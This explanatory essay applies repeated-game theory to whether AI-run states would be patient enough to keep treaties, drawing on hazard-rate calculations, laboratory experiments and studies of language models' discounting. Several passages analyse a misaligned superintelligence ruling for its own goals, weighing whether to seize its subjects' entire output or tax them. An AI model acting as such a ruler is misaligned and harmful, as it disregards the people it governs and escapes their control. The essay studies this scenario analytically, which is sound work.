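# Would AI-Run States Be Patient? How Collapse, Takeover, Succession and Changing Goals Shorten Their Horizons

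## Why patience matters for restraint between states

States often gain by keeping to shared limits, such as a cap on missiles, a ban on attacking satellites, or a pause in developing a dangerous technology, even though each state would gain more in the short run by breaking them. Keeping to such a limit is restraint, and breaking it is a breach. No world government punishes a breach, so the parties have to do it themselves, usually by breaching in return. The threat of retaliation deters only a state that cares about what happens later. Game theorists measure that concern with a discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one period ahead compared with the same payoff now. A patient player has a discount factor close to 1.

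States governed by AI systems look, at first sight, like ideal candidates for patience. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the reason in a few lines. Humans are mortal. A digital superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, has no natural lifespan, because copies can replace it. Nearly all of its existence therefore lies in the future, and Thompson concludes that it "is likely to be quite patient". Applied to relations between states, the thought becomes an argument:

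1. AI-run states would have little or no pure time preference. They would not care less about a payoff merely because it comes later.
2. Patient players who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain mutual restraint.
3. So AI-run states could sustain mutual restraint.

The word "patient" is ambiguous in this argument. Premise 2 concerns a player's discount factor, which falls for any reason the player has to doubt that it will collect later payoffs. A state with no pure time preference may still collapse, lose power to a rival, pass to a different government or change its goals. Each of these risks adds to its effective discount rate, which is the sum of pure time preference and the chances of being cut off from the future. The argument requires a low effective discount rate, which low pure time preference does not guarantee. Thompson's reasoning conflates the two by starting from lifespan,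 which is a matter of survival. Even there, a backup copy protects against a failed disk much better than against a coup. Premise 1 is also open to question, since *Why wait?* (2026), a paper on decisions over time, points out that reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes agents impatient by design.

### What an AI-run state would be

An AI-run polity, or AI-run state, is a state in which AI systems make the main governing decisions. The systems might pursue aims set by human principals, who could be a ruler, a ruling group or an electorate. Or they might pursue goals of their own, which may or may not include the welfare of the people they rule.

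Whose patience matters depends on the form of AI rule. An AI system that faithfully serves an eighty-year-old dictator will act on the dictator's horizon, which may be short unless the dictator cares about what comes afterwards. When AI systems rule for their own goals, the horizon depends on how much they value distant payoffs, not on a human lifespan. Thompson considers this second kind of ruler, a misaligned superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight.

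No AI-run state of either form exists. Albania's AI "minister", Diella, falls far short of the definition because it holds one portfolio, fighting corruption in public procurement, in a government of humans. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, describes it as a chatbot that a state agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and that later received ministerial rank. A year later, the agency that developed it was under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Claims about how AI-run states would treat each other therefore rest on theory, on the record of ordinary states and institutions, or on experiments with current models. The rest of this section is almost entirely theory.

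### The dilemma and its repetition

The standard model of restraint is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, tried out a game of this kind on two colleagues in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of the two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). For two states, A and B, the payoffs might look like this, with A's payoff first in each cell:

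| | B keeps restraint | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaches | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

By convention, T (temptation) is the payoff for breaching while the other state holds back, R (reward) is the payoff for mutual restraint, and P (punishment) is the payoff for mutual breach. Here T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. The units are arbitrary; the game is a dilemma because of the order of the payoffs.

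Suppose the two states meet only once. If B holds back, A gets 5 by breaching and 3 by holding back. If B breaches, A gets 1 by breaching and 0 by holding back. A does better by breaching either way, and so does B. Both therefore breach, and each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Some problems of restraint can be solved without the threat of later punishment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models superpowers deciding whether to develop superintelligence, and finds that under certain conditions a moratorium serves a state's own interest. This result depends largely on how bad the state thinks losing control of the technology would be. A state that thinks it would be bad enough has no wish to breach the moratorium, even if no punishment would follow. Patience becomes important when states are still tempted to breach.

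When states deal with each other repeatedly, each can punish the other's breach later. The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Each side leaves the other's alone because an attack would put its own at risk. Such a threat works only if the states care enough about later payoffs and think further dealings are likely enough. Political scientists call the influence of expected rewards and punishments on present choices the shadow of the future. In the theory Fearon discusses, international institutions may lengthen this shadow by making dealings regular and cheating easier to spot.

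This restraint breaks down if both states know which round is the last. No punishment can follow a breach in that round, so both states breach. In the round before it, neither state has any future restraint to lose, so both breach there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Human players mostly don't act on this reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in long games of fixed length, they behave much as they do in games with no fixed end, except in the final few rounds. It is less clear whether AI systems would do the same, because several explanations of the human result rely on limits to what players know or can compute, and more capable players might have fewer such limits.

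Relations between states seldom have an agreed final round, so theorists usually study a game that continues after each round with some fixed probability. John Nash, in comments on a draft of Flood's report, noted that a fixed chance of ending is mathematically equivalent to a fixed discount on later payoffs, so the same formula can cover both the risk of collapse and impatience. Cooperation can still fail when the end is uncertain. If both players can foresee that the chance of another round will drop and stay low, they can work out when punishment will stop deterring defection, and cooperation unravels backward from that point.

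### How much patience the grim trigger needs

The simplest way to sustain restraint is a strategy called grim trigger: keep restraint until the other side breaches, then breach in every later round. Suppose both states follow it, and write δ for the discount factor. A state that never breaches receives R in every round, and the total, in today's terms, is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A state that breaches now receives T once. From the next round on, the other side retaliates and each gets P:

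T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Restraint is worth keeping if the total from restraint is at least as large as the total from breach:

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δT + δP. Moving the terms in δ to the left and R to the right gives

δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, or δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A state with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 30 from lasting restraint and 14 from breach, so it holds back. With a factor of 0.4, it gets 5 from restraint and about 5.7 from breach, so it breaches. At 0.5, restraint and breach are both worth 6.

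It is enough to check whether a state would benefit overall from breaching in the current round, because the game looks the same at the start of every round. The threat of punishment is also credible because, once each side expects the other to breach forever, a state gets 1 by breaching and 0 by holding back.

A threshold of one half is modest, but it depends heavily on the payoffs. If the temptation rises from 5 to 9, the threshold rises to 0.75. If the temptation stays at 5 but the punishment is milder, so that mutual breach yields 2, the threshold is about 0.67. In the extreme case, a breach is so decisive that the victim can never make the winner worse off than under restraint. P is then at least as large as R, the threshold is 1 or more, and no amount of patience can sustain restraint. The length of a period also matters. It equals the response lag, the time between a breach and the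 start of its punishment, and a state that halves the value of a payoff for a one-week delay is far less patient than one that halves it for a ten-year delay.

Thompson derives a condition of the same form for a superintelligence that rules over people. It can seize everything they produce once and live off a ruined economy afterwards, or tax them moderately forever. Taxing is the better choice if the discount factor is at least the ruler's extra gain now from seizing rather than taxing, divided by the gap between the one-time haul and the poor yield that follows. The punishment for seizing is the subjects' lost output, rather than a rival's retaliation as it would be between states, but patience supports restraint in both cases. In Thompson's models, the worst outcome for humanity occurs only if the superintelligence is short-sighted, immune to sanctions and impossible to flee.

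Grim trigger is the harshest credible punishment in this game, so 0.5 is the least patience that can support unbroken restraint with these payoffs. Milder strategies may need more. Tit for tat starts with restraint and then copies the other side's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against sixty-three entrants who had seen the results of the first. But a state facing tit for tat can breach in one round, hold back and accept punishment in the next, and then breach again. With these payoffs, that cycle beats steady restraint unless the discount factor is at least two-thirds. Tit for tat therefore requires more patience than grim trigger, but it returns to restraint once the other side does, whereas under grim trigger a single accident, or a satellite failure mistaken for an attack, ends restraint for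 good.

### Possible, but not certain

Premise 2 of the argument rests on a more general result called the folk theorem. According to the theorem, if players are patient enough and the game has no known end, they can sustain almost any pattern of play that leaves each player better off, on average, than the others could force it to be. These patterns include permanent restraint, as well as restraint in only half or a tenth of the rounds. Each pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone.

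Permanent mutual breach is also an equilibrium. If A expects B to breach in every round whatever A does, A's best reply is to breach, even with a discount factor of 0.99. The folk theorem shows which outcomes patient players could sustain, but not which one they will reach. That depends on their history, what they say to each other and what each expects the other to do. Two perfectly patient AI-run states that began as enemies might rationally stay enemies indefinitely. So even if both premises are granted, the theory supports nothing stronger than the "could" in the argument's conclusion.

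Patience can also make agreements harder to reach. Fearon points out that states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty on arms, trade or the environment, and each side prefers the versions that favour it. In Fearon's model, states first bargain over the terms and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce them. A long shadow of the future helps with enforcement, but it also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms, because they expect the deal to last. Fearon argues that this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than the standard theory, in which a long shadow makes cooperation easier. On this account, very patient AI-run states might take a long time to agree on treaties, even if they reliably kept them afterwards.

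A shift in power creates a worse problem, because patience can then encourage war. Suppose a state expects its rival to become much stronger and knows that the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit that strength. The more the declining state values the years in which it will be weaker, the more reason it has to fight now.

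## How the chance of an ending adds to the discount rate

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin show how risk alone leads to discounting with the example of a blackbird waiting beside a bush for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat all the berries, ripe or not. If the crows come at a constant hazard rate of 10% a day and the berries need a week to ripen, the blackbird has about a one-half chance of getting them. It should therefore value next week's meal at half a meal today, even if it would be just as happy to eat next week as now.

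If the hazard rate is h, the chance of getting through a short interval Δ without an ending is about 1 − hΔ. A span of time t contains t/Δ such intervals, and multiplying their survival chances gives (1 − hΔ)^(t/Δ), which approaches e^(−ht) as the intervals shrink. Even a player who does not mind waiting therefore values a payoff V due at time t at e^(−ht)V today.

Economists usually credit the idea to Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), in which a person planning a lifetime's spending weights the enjoyment of later consumption by the chance of living to have it. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy 2005) traces the concern back to Rae in 1834 and notes that people can lose a later payoff for reasons other than death, such as a broken promise or the disappearance of the reward.

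Pure time preference at a rate r multiplies a payoff at time t by a further e^(−rt). Several separate hazards, h1, h2 and so on, each multiply it by a factor of their own, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. One period of the game lasts as long as the response lag L, so the weight on a payoff one period ahead is

δ = e^(−(r + h1 + h2 + …)L).

This is the effective discount factor, and the sum in the inner brackets is the effective discount rate. Suppose a state has a pure time preference of 1% a year, a 2% hazard of collapse, a 1% hazard of takeover and a response lag of five years. The rates add up to 4% a year, the exponent is −0.2, and δ is about 0.82. A state with no pure time preference and a total hazard of 4% a year has the same discount factor. Halevy argues that someone observing a person's choices sees only the total discounting, which mixes time preference with the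 chance of collecting the reward. Similarly, an observer can't tell from a treaty breach alone whether a state is impatient or expects to fall.

The formula applies when the hazard is constant and known, and the event cuts the state off from all later payoffs. An event that cuts off only some of them, as a change of government may, adds only part of its hazard to the discount rate.

### How much hazard restraint can bear

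Under grim trigger, restraint holds if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Grant the claim that AI-run states have no pure time preference, so that r = 0, and write H for the total hazard. The condition becomes

e^(−HL) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

HL ≤ ln[(T − P)/(T − R)].

The left side is the hazard that builds up during one response lag. The right side depends only on the payoffs and sets an upper limit on that hazard. If r is positive, pure time preference counts toward the same limit, which leaves less room for hazards.

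With the payoffs used so far (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the budget is ln 2, or about 0.69. If punishment takes a year to begin, restraint holds at any total hazard up to 69% a year. Because this rate applies at each moment only to a state that is still standing, it gives a 50% chance of an ending within the year, not 69%. Very few governments are that fragile, so in a case like this almost any state, AI-run or not, lasts long enough for restraint to hold.

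The limit is much lower when the temptation is larger and the response is slower. Suppose T is 41, which puts the threshold at 38/40, or 0.95, and punishment takes ten years to begin. The total hazard over those ten years can then be at most ln(40/38), or about 0.051. That limits the hazard to about 0.51% a year, which corresponds to an average wait of nearly two centuries before an ending. In this hard case, the limit is about 135 times lower than before. The larger temptation lowers it by a factor of 13.5 and the longer lag by a factor of 10.

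The table gives the highest total hazard, per year, at which restraint still holds.

| Response lag | T = 5 (threshold 0.5) | T = 9 (threshold 0.75) | T = 41 (threshold 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 832% | 345% | 62% |
| One year | 69% | 29% | 5.1% |
| Ten years | 6.9% | 2.9% | 0.51% |

(A rate above 100% a year is possible. At 832%, endings come about every six weeks on average.)

These figures hold the payoffs per period fixed as the period gets longer. If the payoffs arrive as steady flows, this assumption does not affect the threshold, because a longer period scales T, R and P by the same factor. The assumption matters if the gain from a breach arrives all at once.

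So the chance of an ending is decisive in fairly few dealings, those where a state gains a great deal by breaking an agreement and the victim needs years to respond. Secretly developing a decisive weapon might be such a breach, but exceeding a fishing quota is not.

### The fall of either side ends the bargain

The total hazard, H, should include the hazards of both states. If B falls, it can no longer punish A for a breach, and A can no longer benefit from B's restraint. A's future conduct towards B therefore matters only while both states survive.

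*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) analyses a partnership of this kind, which ends as soon as either partner leaves. If each partner independently has a probability δ of staying for another round, the partnership continues with probability δ², which takes the place of the discount factor. The hazard rate for the partnership is the sum of the two partners' hazard rates.

In the hard case, the bargain can fail because the two states' hazards add. A total hazard of 0.5% a year gives a discount factor of e^(−0.05), or 0.951, which just passes the threshold of 0.95. If each state faces 0.5% a year, each would conclude from its own hazard alone that it was patient enough, but the total is 1%, the factor is 0.905, and restraint fails.

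A durable state can thus lose most of the benefit of its durability when it deals with a fragile one. If A's hazard is 0.1% a year and B's is 5%, the total hazard is 5.1% a year, and over a ten-year lag the discount factor is about 0.6 for both. Even if an AI-run state made itself almost immune to collapse, it would be only slightly more patient towards a neighbour that had not done so.

A shock that would bring down both states counts only once in the total risk. If each state faces a 0.5% risk a year, all of it from a single danger that would destroy both, the total is still 0.5% and the bargain holds. If only 0.3 of each state's 0.5 percentage points is shared, the total is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.7%, which is too high for the bargain to hold. Two states that run on the same AI model might share much of their risk, since a flaw in the model could disable both. This would make them more patient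 towards each other than two equally fragile states with unrelated systems.

### Gains that outlast the ending

The calculation requires that the gains from a breach disappear along with the state. It does not depend on how bad the ending itself is. Whether collapse is a catastrophe or a mild inconvenience, it does not affect the comparison between a state that breached and one that did not, as long as it is equally bad for both.

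Sometimes the gains from a breach outlast the government. A ruling family may have moved the proceeds abroad, or the population may keep a conquered province under the next government. Suppose a breach leaves behind something worth 4 to the decision-maker whenever the ending comes. With a constant hazard, an ending is certain eventually, and without pure time preference, the delay does not reduce the value, so the full 4 adds to the temptation, T, which rises from 5 to 9. With a one-year lag, the tolerable hazard falls from 69% to 29% a year. The basic formula therefore understates the motive to breach for a government that expects to fall but can keep its gains.

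Unbroken restraint can also leave a legacy, such as orbits free of debris or a population that has not been through a war. Suppose this legacy is worth 2 and a breach would destroy it. Losing it would cancel the whole extra gain from breaching, which was 5 − 3. The state then continues its restraint however soon it expects to fall, even without a threat of punishment. An AI system might be in this position if it governed for the sake of people who would outlive the state, but not if it cared only about what happened while it held power.

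### Why speed alone does not help

AI-run states might detect and answer a breach much faster than human governments do. A shorter response lag lowers HL and so makes these states more patient, but only if the hazards do not speed up as well.

Suppose that everything in the hard case happens ten times faster. The response lag falls from ten years to one, but coups, arms races and institutional breakdowns also become ten times as frequent, so a total hazard of 0.5% a year becomes 5%. HL stays at 0.05 and the discount factor at 0.951. Speed helps against hazards that don't become more frequent as well, such as volcanic eruptions and solar storms, but it helps much less against dangers that arise from the same fast systems that govern.

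The speed of light sets a minimum for some response lags. A government at the nearest star would learn of a breach on Earth a little over four years later, and its response would take at least as long to arrive, so the lag is at least eight and a half years however quickly anyone thinks. At a total hazard of 0.5% a year, the discount factor over that lag is about 0.96. If life at both ends speeds up tenfold and the hazard rises to 5%, the factor drops to 0.65, so a faster civilisation is less patient over long distances. Within the solar system the delays are minutes or hours, which matter only if upheavals are nearly as quick. Moving ships and building factories also take time, though machines could presumably shorten some of that.

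The case for punishing a breach quickly is weaker still when the prize comes in one lump, because the hazard then matters even if punishment is instant. Suppose a breach brings 38 at once, and the punishment costs the breacher 2 a year from the moment it begins. If H is the yearly hazard and L is the lag in years before punishment begins, the expected cost of the punishment is 2e^(−HL)/H. With no lag, this is 2/H, which exceeds 38 only if the hazard is below about 5.3% a year. With a ten-year lag, the hazard must be below about 3.7%. Removing the ten-year lag therefore raises the highest hazard at which punishment deters the breach by less than half, because deterrence depends on many years of punishment, and a state that expects to fall soon does not expect to suffer most of them.

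Faster play can also make cooperation harder when the states cannot observe each other clearly. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compared three changes to a repeated game: a lower interest rate (which acts as the effective discount rate), a shorter period during which each side's action stays fixed, and a shorter delay before information arrives. The three changes are equivalent if each side sees exactly what the other did. When monitoring is noisy, a lower interest rate always widens the scope for cooperation, but shortening either the period or the delay always narrows it if the interest rate is already small.

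The satellites from the previous section illustrate why. When a satellite goes silent for a day, its owner cannot tell an attack from a broken antenna. An owner that must decide that evening can either punish on weak evidence, which ends the bargain over many innocent faults, or let the silence pass, which encourages attacks. A year's record of silences is far more informative, and a state that waits for it can punish only patterns that accidents rarely produce. So hazard and lag are not interchangeable when monitoring is noisy. Making both states more durable still helps, but making them respond faster may not, and the result of Pearce and colleagues applies specifically to players who are already patient.

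### Believed hazard and actual hazard

A state chooses based on the hazard it believes it faces, but how long the bargain lasts depends on the actual hazard, which may be higher or lower.

In the hard case, if both states believe the total hazard is 0.3% a year when it is really 3%, they keep restraint because their discount factor is 0.97. But the bargain will last 33 years on average, not the 333 they expect. If they instead believe the hazard is 3% when it is really 0.3%, their discount factor is 0.74 and they breach at once, giving up a bargain that would have lasted 333 years on average.

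So evidence that a state is fragile can end restraint even when the real danger has not changed, which gives a state a reason to look durable whether or not it is. Each state's beliefs about the other's beliefs also matter. Even if A is confident that both states are secure, it will breach if it thinks B expects A to fall, because it should then expect B to breach.

A state may also know when it will end, for instance because the AI system that runs it has a fixed shutdown date. If both sides know the date, neither has a reason to show restraint in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the present. Salmi shows that private knowledge need not have this effect. In her model, each partner knows its own exit date but not the other's, and a partner loses less by cooperating than the other gains. A partner who knows that the next round will be its last will stop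 cooperating in that round. But the other partner, who probably has a later date, still expects cooperation to continue and will cooperate in that round only if nothing has gone wrong before. So the departing partner cooperates now to secure the other's cooperation in the last round. When the exit dates are independent, the condition for cooperation is the same as if neither partner knew its own date.

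Cooperation is harder to sustain when the partners' end dates are correlated. If each partner gives up 1 to cooperate and the other gains 3, the simple trigger strategy works only when the chance that both have the same date is below one half. Above that, a partner nearing its end suspects that the other is too. Salmi constructs a subtler strategy in which partners begin to randomise as their dates approach. It sustains cooperation through most of the game as long as the dates are not certain to coincide and the hazard per round is low enough. By this reasoning, at least, an AI-run state with a planned end would damage its bargains less by keeping the date secret than by announcing it.

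### Experiments with random endings

Laboratory experiments come close to isolating the effect of hazard. Players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, and after each round the game continues or ends at random. Because the rounds follow one another quickly and players are paid at the end of the session, pure time preference has little effect. Like the AI-run state in the argument, the players have no reason to favour the present except that the game may stop.

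In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play games for money on computers. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die in public after each round to decide whether the game continued. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters, depending on the treatment. In the other half, the games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, to match the average lengths of the dice games. No two players met in more than one game.

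From the fourth game onward, when players had some experience, they cooperated about 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was one half, and 37% when it was three quarters. Length alone does not explain the rise, because players also cooperated more in dice games with an expected length of four rounds than in games that were sure to last four. In the first round, the rates were 46% and 35%. By the fourth, they had fallen to 35% and 11%.

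Dal Bó also tested the threshold by using two sets of payoffs. By the grim-trigger formula, the threshold is 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second, so when the chance of continuing was one half, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium only under the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second. The threshold clearly mattered, but mutual cooperation was uncommon even above it.

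Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 players and 157,170 choices. They found that the chance of another round affects cooperation more as players gain practice. For one typical set of payoffs, their estimates imply that raising this chance from about 10% to about 90% increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a player's first game, and from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. This learning depends on playing the game many times against different partners. States rarely get that much practice with arms treaties, though AI systems might get the equivalent in simulation.

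Passing the threshold did not guarantee cooperation. In the first round of the seventh game, 14% of players cooperated when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49% did when it could. Results varied widely among treatments above the threshold, partly because players do not know what the other side will do. The grim-trigger formula leaves out how much a player loses by cooperating when the other side defects, but players clearly cared about that loss.

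Under a stricter test that accounts for that loss, grim trigger must still be the better choice when the other side is equally likely to play grim trigger or to breach in every round. With the original payoffs, this requires a discount factor of at least 0.6, up from 0.5. With a one-year lag, the tolerable hazard drops from 69% a year to 51%. In the hard case, the limit barely changes because the temptation is much larger than the loss from holding back alone. In the pooled experiments, 56% of players cooperated in the first round of the seventh game when their treatment passed the stricter test, and 16% when it did not. Dal Bó and Fréchette observed high cooperation only where conditions were very favourable. The tolerable hazard is best read as a ceiling, since people often fail to cooperate even when the hazard is well below it.

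In experiments, people respond to a chance of ending roughly as they do to a shrinking payoff, though the formula treats the two as exactly equivalent. Fréchette and Yuksel (2025), in *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory*, compared random termination with three designs that separate the discount factor from the expected number of rounds. In some of these, payoffs shrink by a fixed proportion each round while the game is certain to continue. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's summary, cooperation was higher under every design when the payoffs made it an equilibrium, and the effect was largest under pure random termination.

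The experiments also provide evidence about how likely players think an ending is. When Dal Bó asked players how long the dice games would last, their guesses averaged 1.96 and 3.81 rounds, and the correct answers were 2 and 4. But in the pooled data, a player whose last game ran for fifteen rounds was about six percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next game than one whose last game ran for five, although the length of one game has no bearing on the next.

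*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) removed uncertainty about the opponent by telling people they faced a computer programmed to play grim trigger. The right policy was to cooperate throughout if the chance of continuing was above one half, and to defect throughout if it was below. In a group of university students, first-round cooperation rose from 10% when the chance was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7, a stronger response than in games between people. Yet only 1 to 3% of participants, depending on the group, followed the right policy without error.

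One common error was to cooperate at first and then defect in a round that the player guessed would be the last. Players had no basis for this guess, because the chance of an ending was the same in every round. They may have felt that a game that had gone on for a while was due to stop. A government that reasoned this way would grow less patient with every year it survived, even if its actual risk of ending stayed constant. The error became more common as players gained experience, and there were signs that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more prone to it. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tests language models in the same games, some ended by a roll of the dice and others fixed in length.

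## Whether AI systems are patient to begin with

The limits on hazard worked out so far assume that AI-run states have no pure time preference. Any such preference would count toward the same limits. With a temptation of 41 and a ten-year response lag, a state that discounts later payoffs by even 1% a year will breach, however safe it is. With a temptation of 5 and a one-year lag, it could discount by 30% a year and still tolerate a hazard of 39%. The assumption of low time preference therefore has to be almost exactly true where a breach pays most and punishment comes slowest, but it can be badly wrong in everyday dealings without doing much harm.

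### Reasons to expect patience

Part of human impatience has a biological explanation that does not apply to software. Natural selection plausibly favoured ancestors who ate and reproduced early, because some of those who waited died first. The taste for early rewards persists even in people who are in no danger, so it is a pure time preference and not a response to risk. An AI system has no such ancestry, and it does not age. The argument is weaker for language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because they learn from human writing and may pick up human attitudes to waiting.

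Another argument relies on selection and does not depend on how AI systems start out. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) studied which investors survive in a market over the long run. If all investors forecast equally well and can trade claims on any future event, the patient ones save more, so their share of the economy grows. In a simple version of the model, the ratio between two investors' consumption is multiplied each period by the ratio of their discount factors. If one has a factor of 0.99 and the other 0.97, and they start out equal, the patient investor has about 88% of their combined consumption after 100 periods and 98% after 200. But a patient investor who forecasts badly can still lose to a less patient one who forecasts well.

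In *Long Views Are Coming*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) extends this idea to lineages and institutions. Competition has so far produced creatures and organisations that mostly attend to the short term, but Hanson expects that actors who deliberately plan for the distant future will eventually dominate it. AI systems that can copy themselves and hold assets indefinitely seem like good candidates to become such actors.

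I would not lean hard on this for treaties between states.

This kind of selection needs many generations and secure property. But a handful of AI-run states would have to keep their agreements from the start, and no court would protect the patient ones from seizure. Selection also favors whoever ends up with the most resources, which states can gain by conquest as well as by saving.

### Reasons to expect impatience

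In reinforcement learning, the designer sets how patient a system is by choosing a discount factor, and a higher factor means more patience. The system then learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward discounted at that rate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026), which translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. If an experimenter reports that agents defected at a discount factor of 0.4 and cooperated at 0.6, the experiment has only located the threshold of one half and shows nothing about the learning algorithm.

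That number applies to each training step, and steps can be short. If the system takes one step a second, a factor of 0.99 leaves a reward ten minutes away with about 0.2% of its value. Language models face a related limit even when their training doesn't discount rewards. A training task lasts minutes, hours or perhaps days before it is graded, and no grade depends on what happens ten years later. Training therefore gives a system no direct practice in giving up a success now to benefit a country in the next decade.

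A system trained on short tasks could still care about the next decade, just as a person who has only ever sat short exams can care about the climate. It might acquire goals about the distant future from its instructions or from the text it learned from. The training argument removes a reason to expect patience, but it doesn't show that the system will be short-sighted.

The people an AI system governs for are another source of impatience. Suppose the system has no time preference of its own but faithfully serves an electorate that discounts the future by 3% a year. With a temptation of 41, that rate leaves room for restraint if punishment begins within a year, because the limit is then 5.1%. It leaves none if punishment takes ten years to begin, because the limit falls to 0.51%. The electorate could instruct the system to give future generations equal weight, but the patience would then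 come from the voters' decision, not from the system itself.

### What models choose when money is delayed

Psychologists measure people's time preference by offering them a smaller sum soon or a larger one later. The answers usually fit a hyperbolic curve, on which a reward A after a delay of D days is worth

A / (1 + kD).

A larger k means steeper discounting. Under the exponential discounting used so far, value falls by the same proportion every day. Under hyperbolic discounting, it falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, which can reverse preferences as the rewards get closer. For example, a person with k = 0.013 who is offered $50 today or $60 in 30 days values the $60 at about $43 and takes the $50. If both dates are moved back by a year, they value the $50 at $8.70 and the $60 at $9.78, so they plan to wait for the $60. When the year is up, they take the $50 instead.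 Uncertainty about a hazard can produce a curve of the same shape, so the curve alone does not prove that the preference is hyperbolic.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put such choices to language models. Each model chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 due in 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o lay close to a hyperbola and far from an exponential curve. Across models, the hyperbola fitted better as model size increased. The main analysis excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent curve.

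Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbola has a long tail. The shape alone is weak evidence for this, since a hyperbola can be steep or shallow. Most of the tail also lies beyond the data, which cover delays of up to five years. If the curve is extended forever, an endless stream of equal payoffs becomes infinitely valuable, and no finite temptation could outweigh lasting restraint. The same would be true of impatient humans, which is a good reason not to extend the curve across the life of a state.

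*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measures how steeply language models discount later rewards. It uses the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices between a small sum of money now and a somewhat larger one within about six months. It reports discount rates (k) below 0.005 for language models, three to eight times lower than the human figure of about 0.013. At these rates, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for a person and after between 230 and 620 days for a model.

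So the models were more patient than people, but still much less patient than someone who cares only about earning the most interest. Someone with no time preference who could earn 4% interest would take the later sum unless it grew more slowly than their savings, which corresponds to a k of about 0.0001. The models' values are more than ten times that. Choices about money are also a poor guide to anyone's pure time preference. Unlike a year of peace, money can earn interest or pay off debts, so even a perfectly patient chooser may sensibly prefer it early.

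A more basic problem is that some models may have no stable time preference. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied both the delay and the premium for waiting. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, required less compensation for longer delays, the reverse of discounting. This was not because it was generally unable to compare sums, since when it reasoned before answering, it chose between gambles almost exactly by their average payoff. The larger Qwen3-8B discounted in the usual direction, but only weakly over short delays. Tak and colleagues conclude that models that reason before answering differ systematically from people in how they value time.

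Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that models' time preferences were unstable. Writing out its reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model favour the present more strongly, but made an 8-billion-parameter model oddly patient. Another test offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and said when the money was needed. When it was needed in one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. A version of Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended more on the order of the options than on the amounts. Of 30 models, the only ones that chose correctly in at least 95% of cases were frontier commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and several Claude models. Although this test measures competence rather than patience, a system that fails it has no meaningful discount rate.

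Where a model has a time preference, other people can change it. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under prompts that favoured the future and prompts that favoured the present. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner switched to later rewards under the future-oriented prompts. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, which raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. An AI-run state's patience might then depend on who controls its instructions and weights, so a treaty partner would want to know that as well as the state's current discount rate.

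### Games that may end at any moment

Repeated games bear more directly on restraint. Like the laboratory games with random endings, they test how players respond to the risk of the game ending, not pure time preference.

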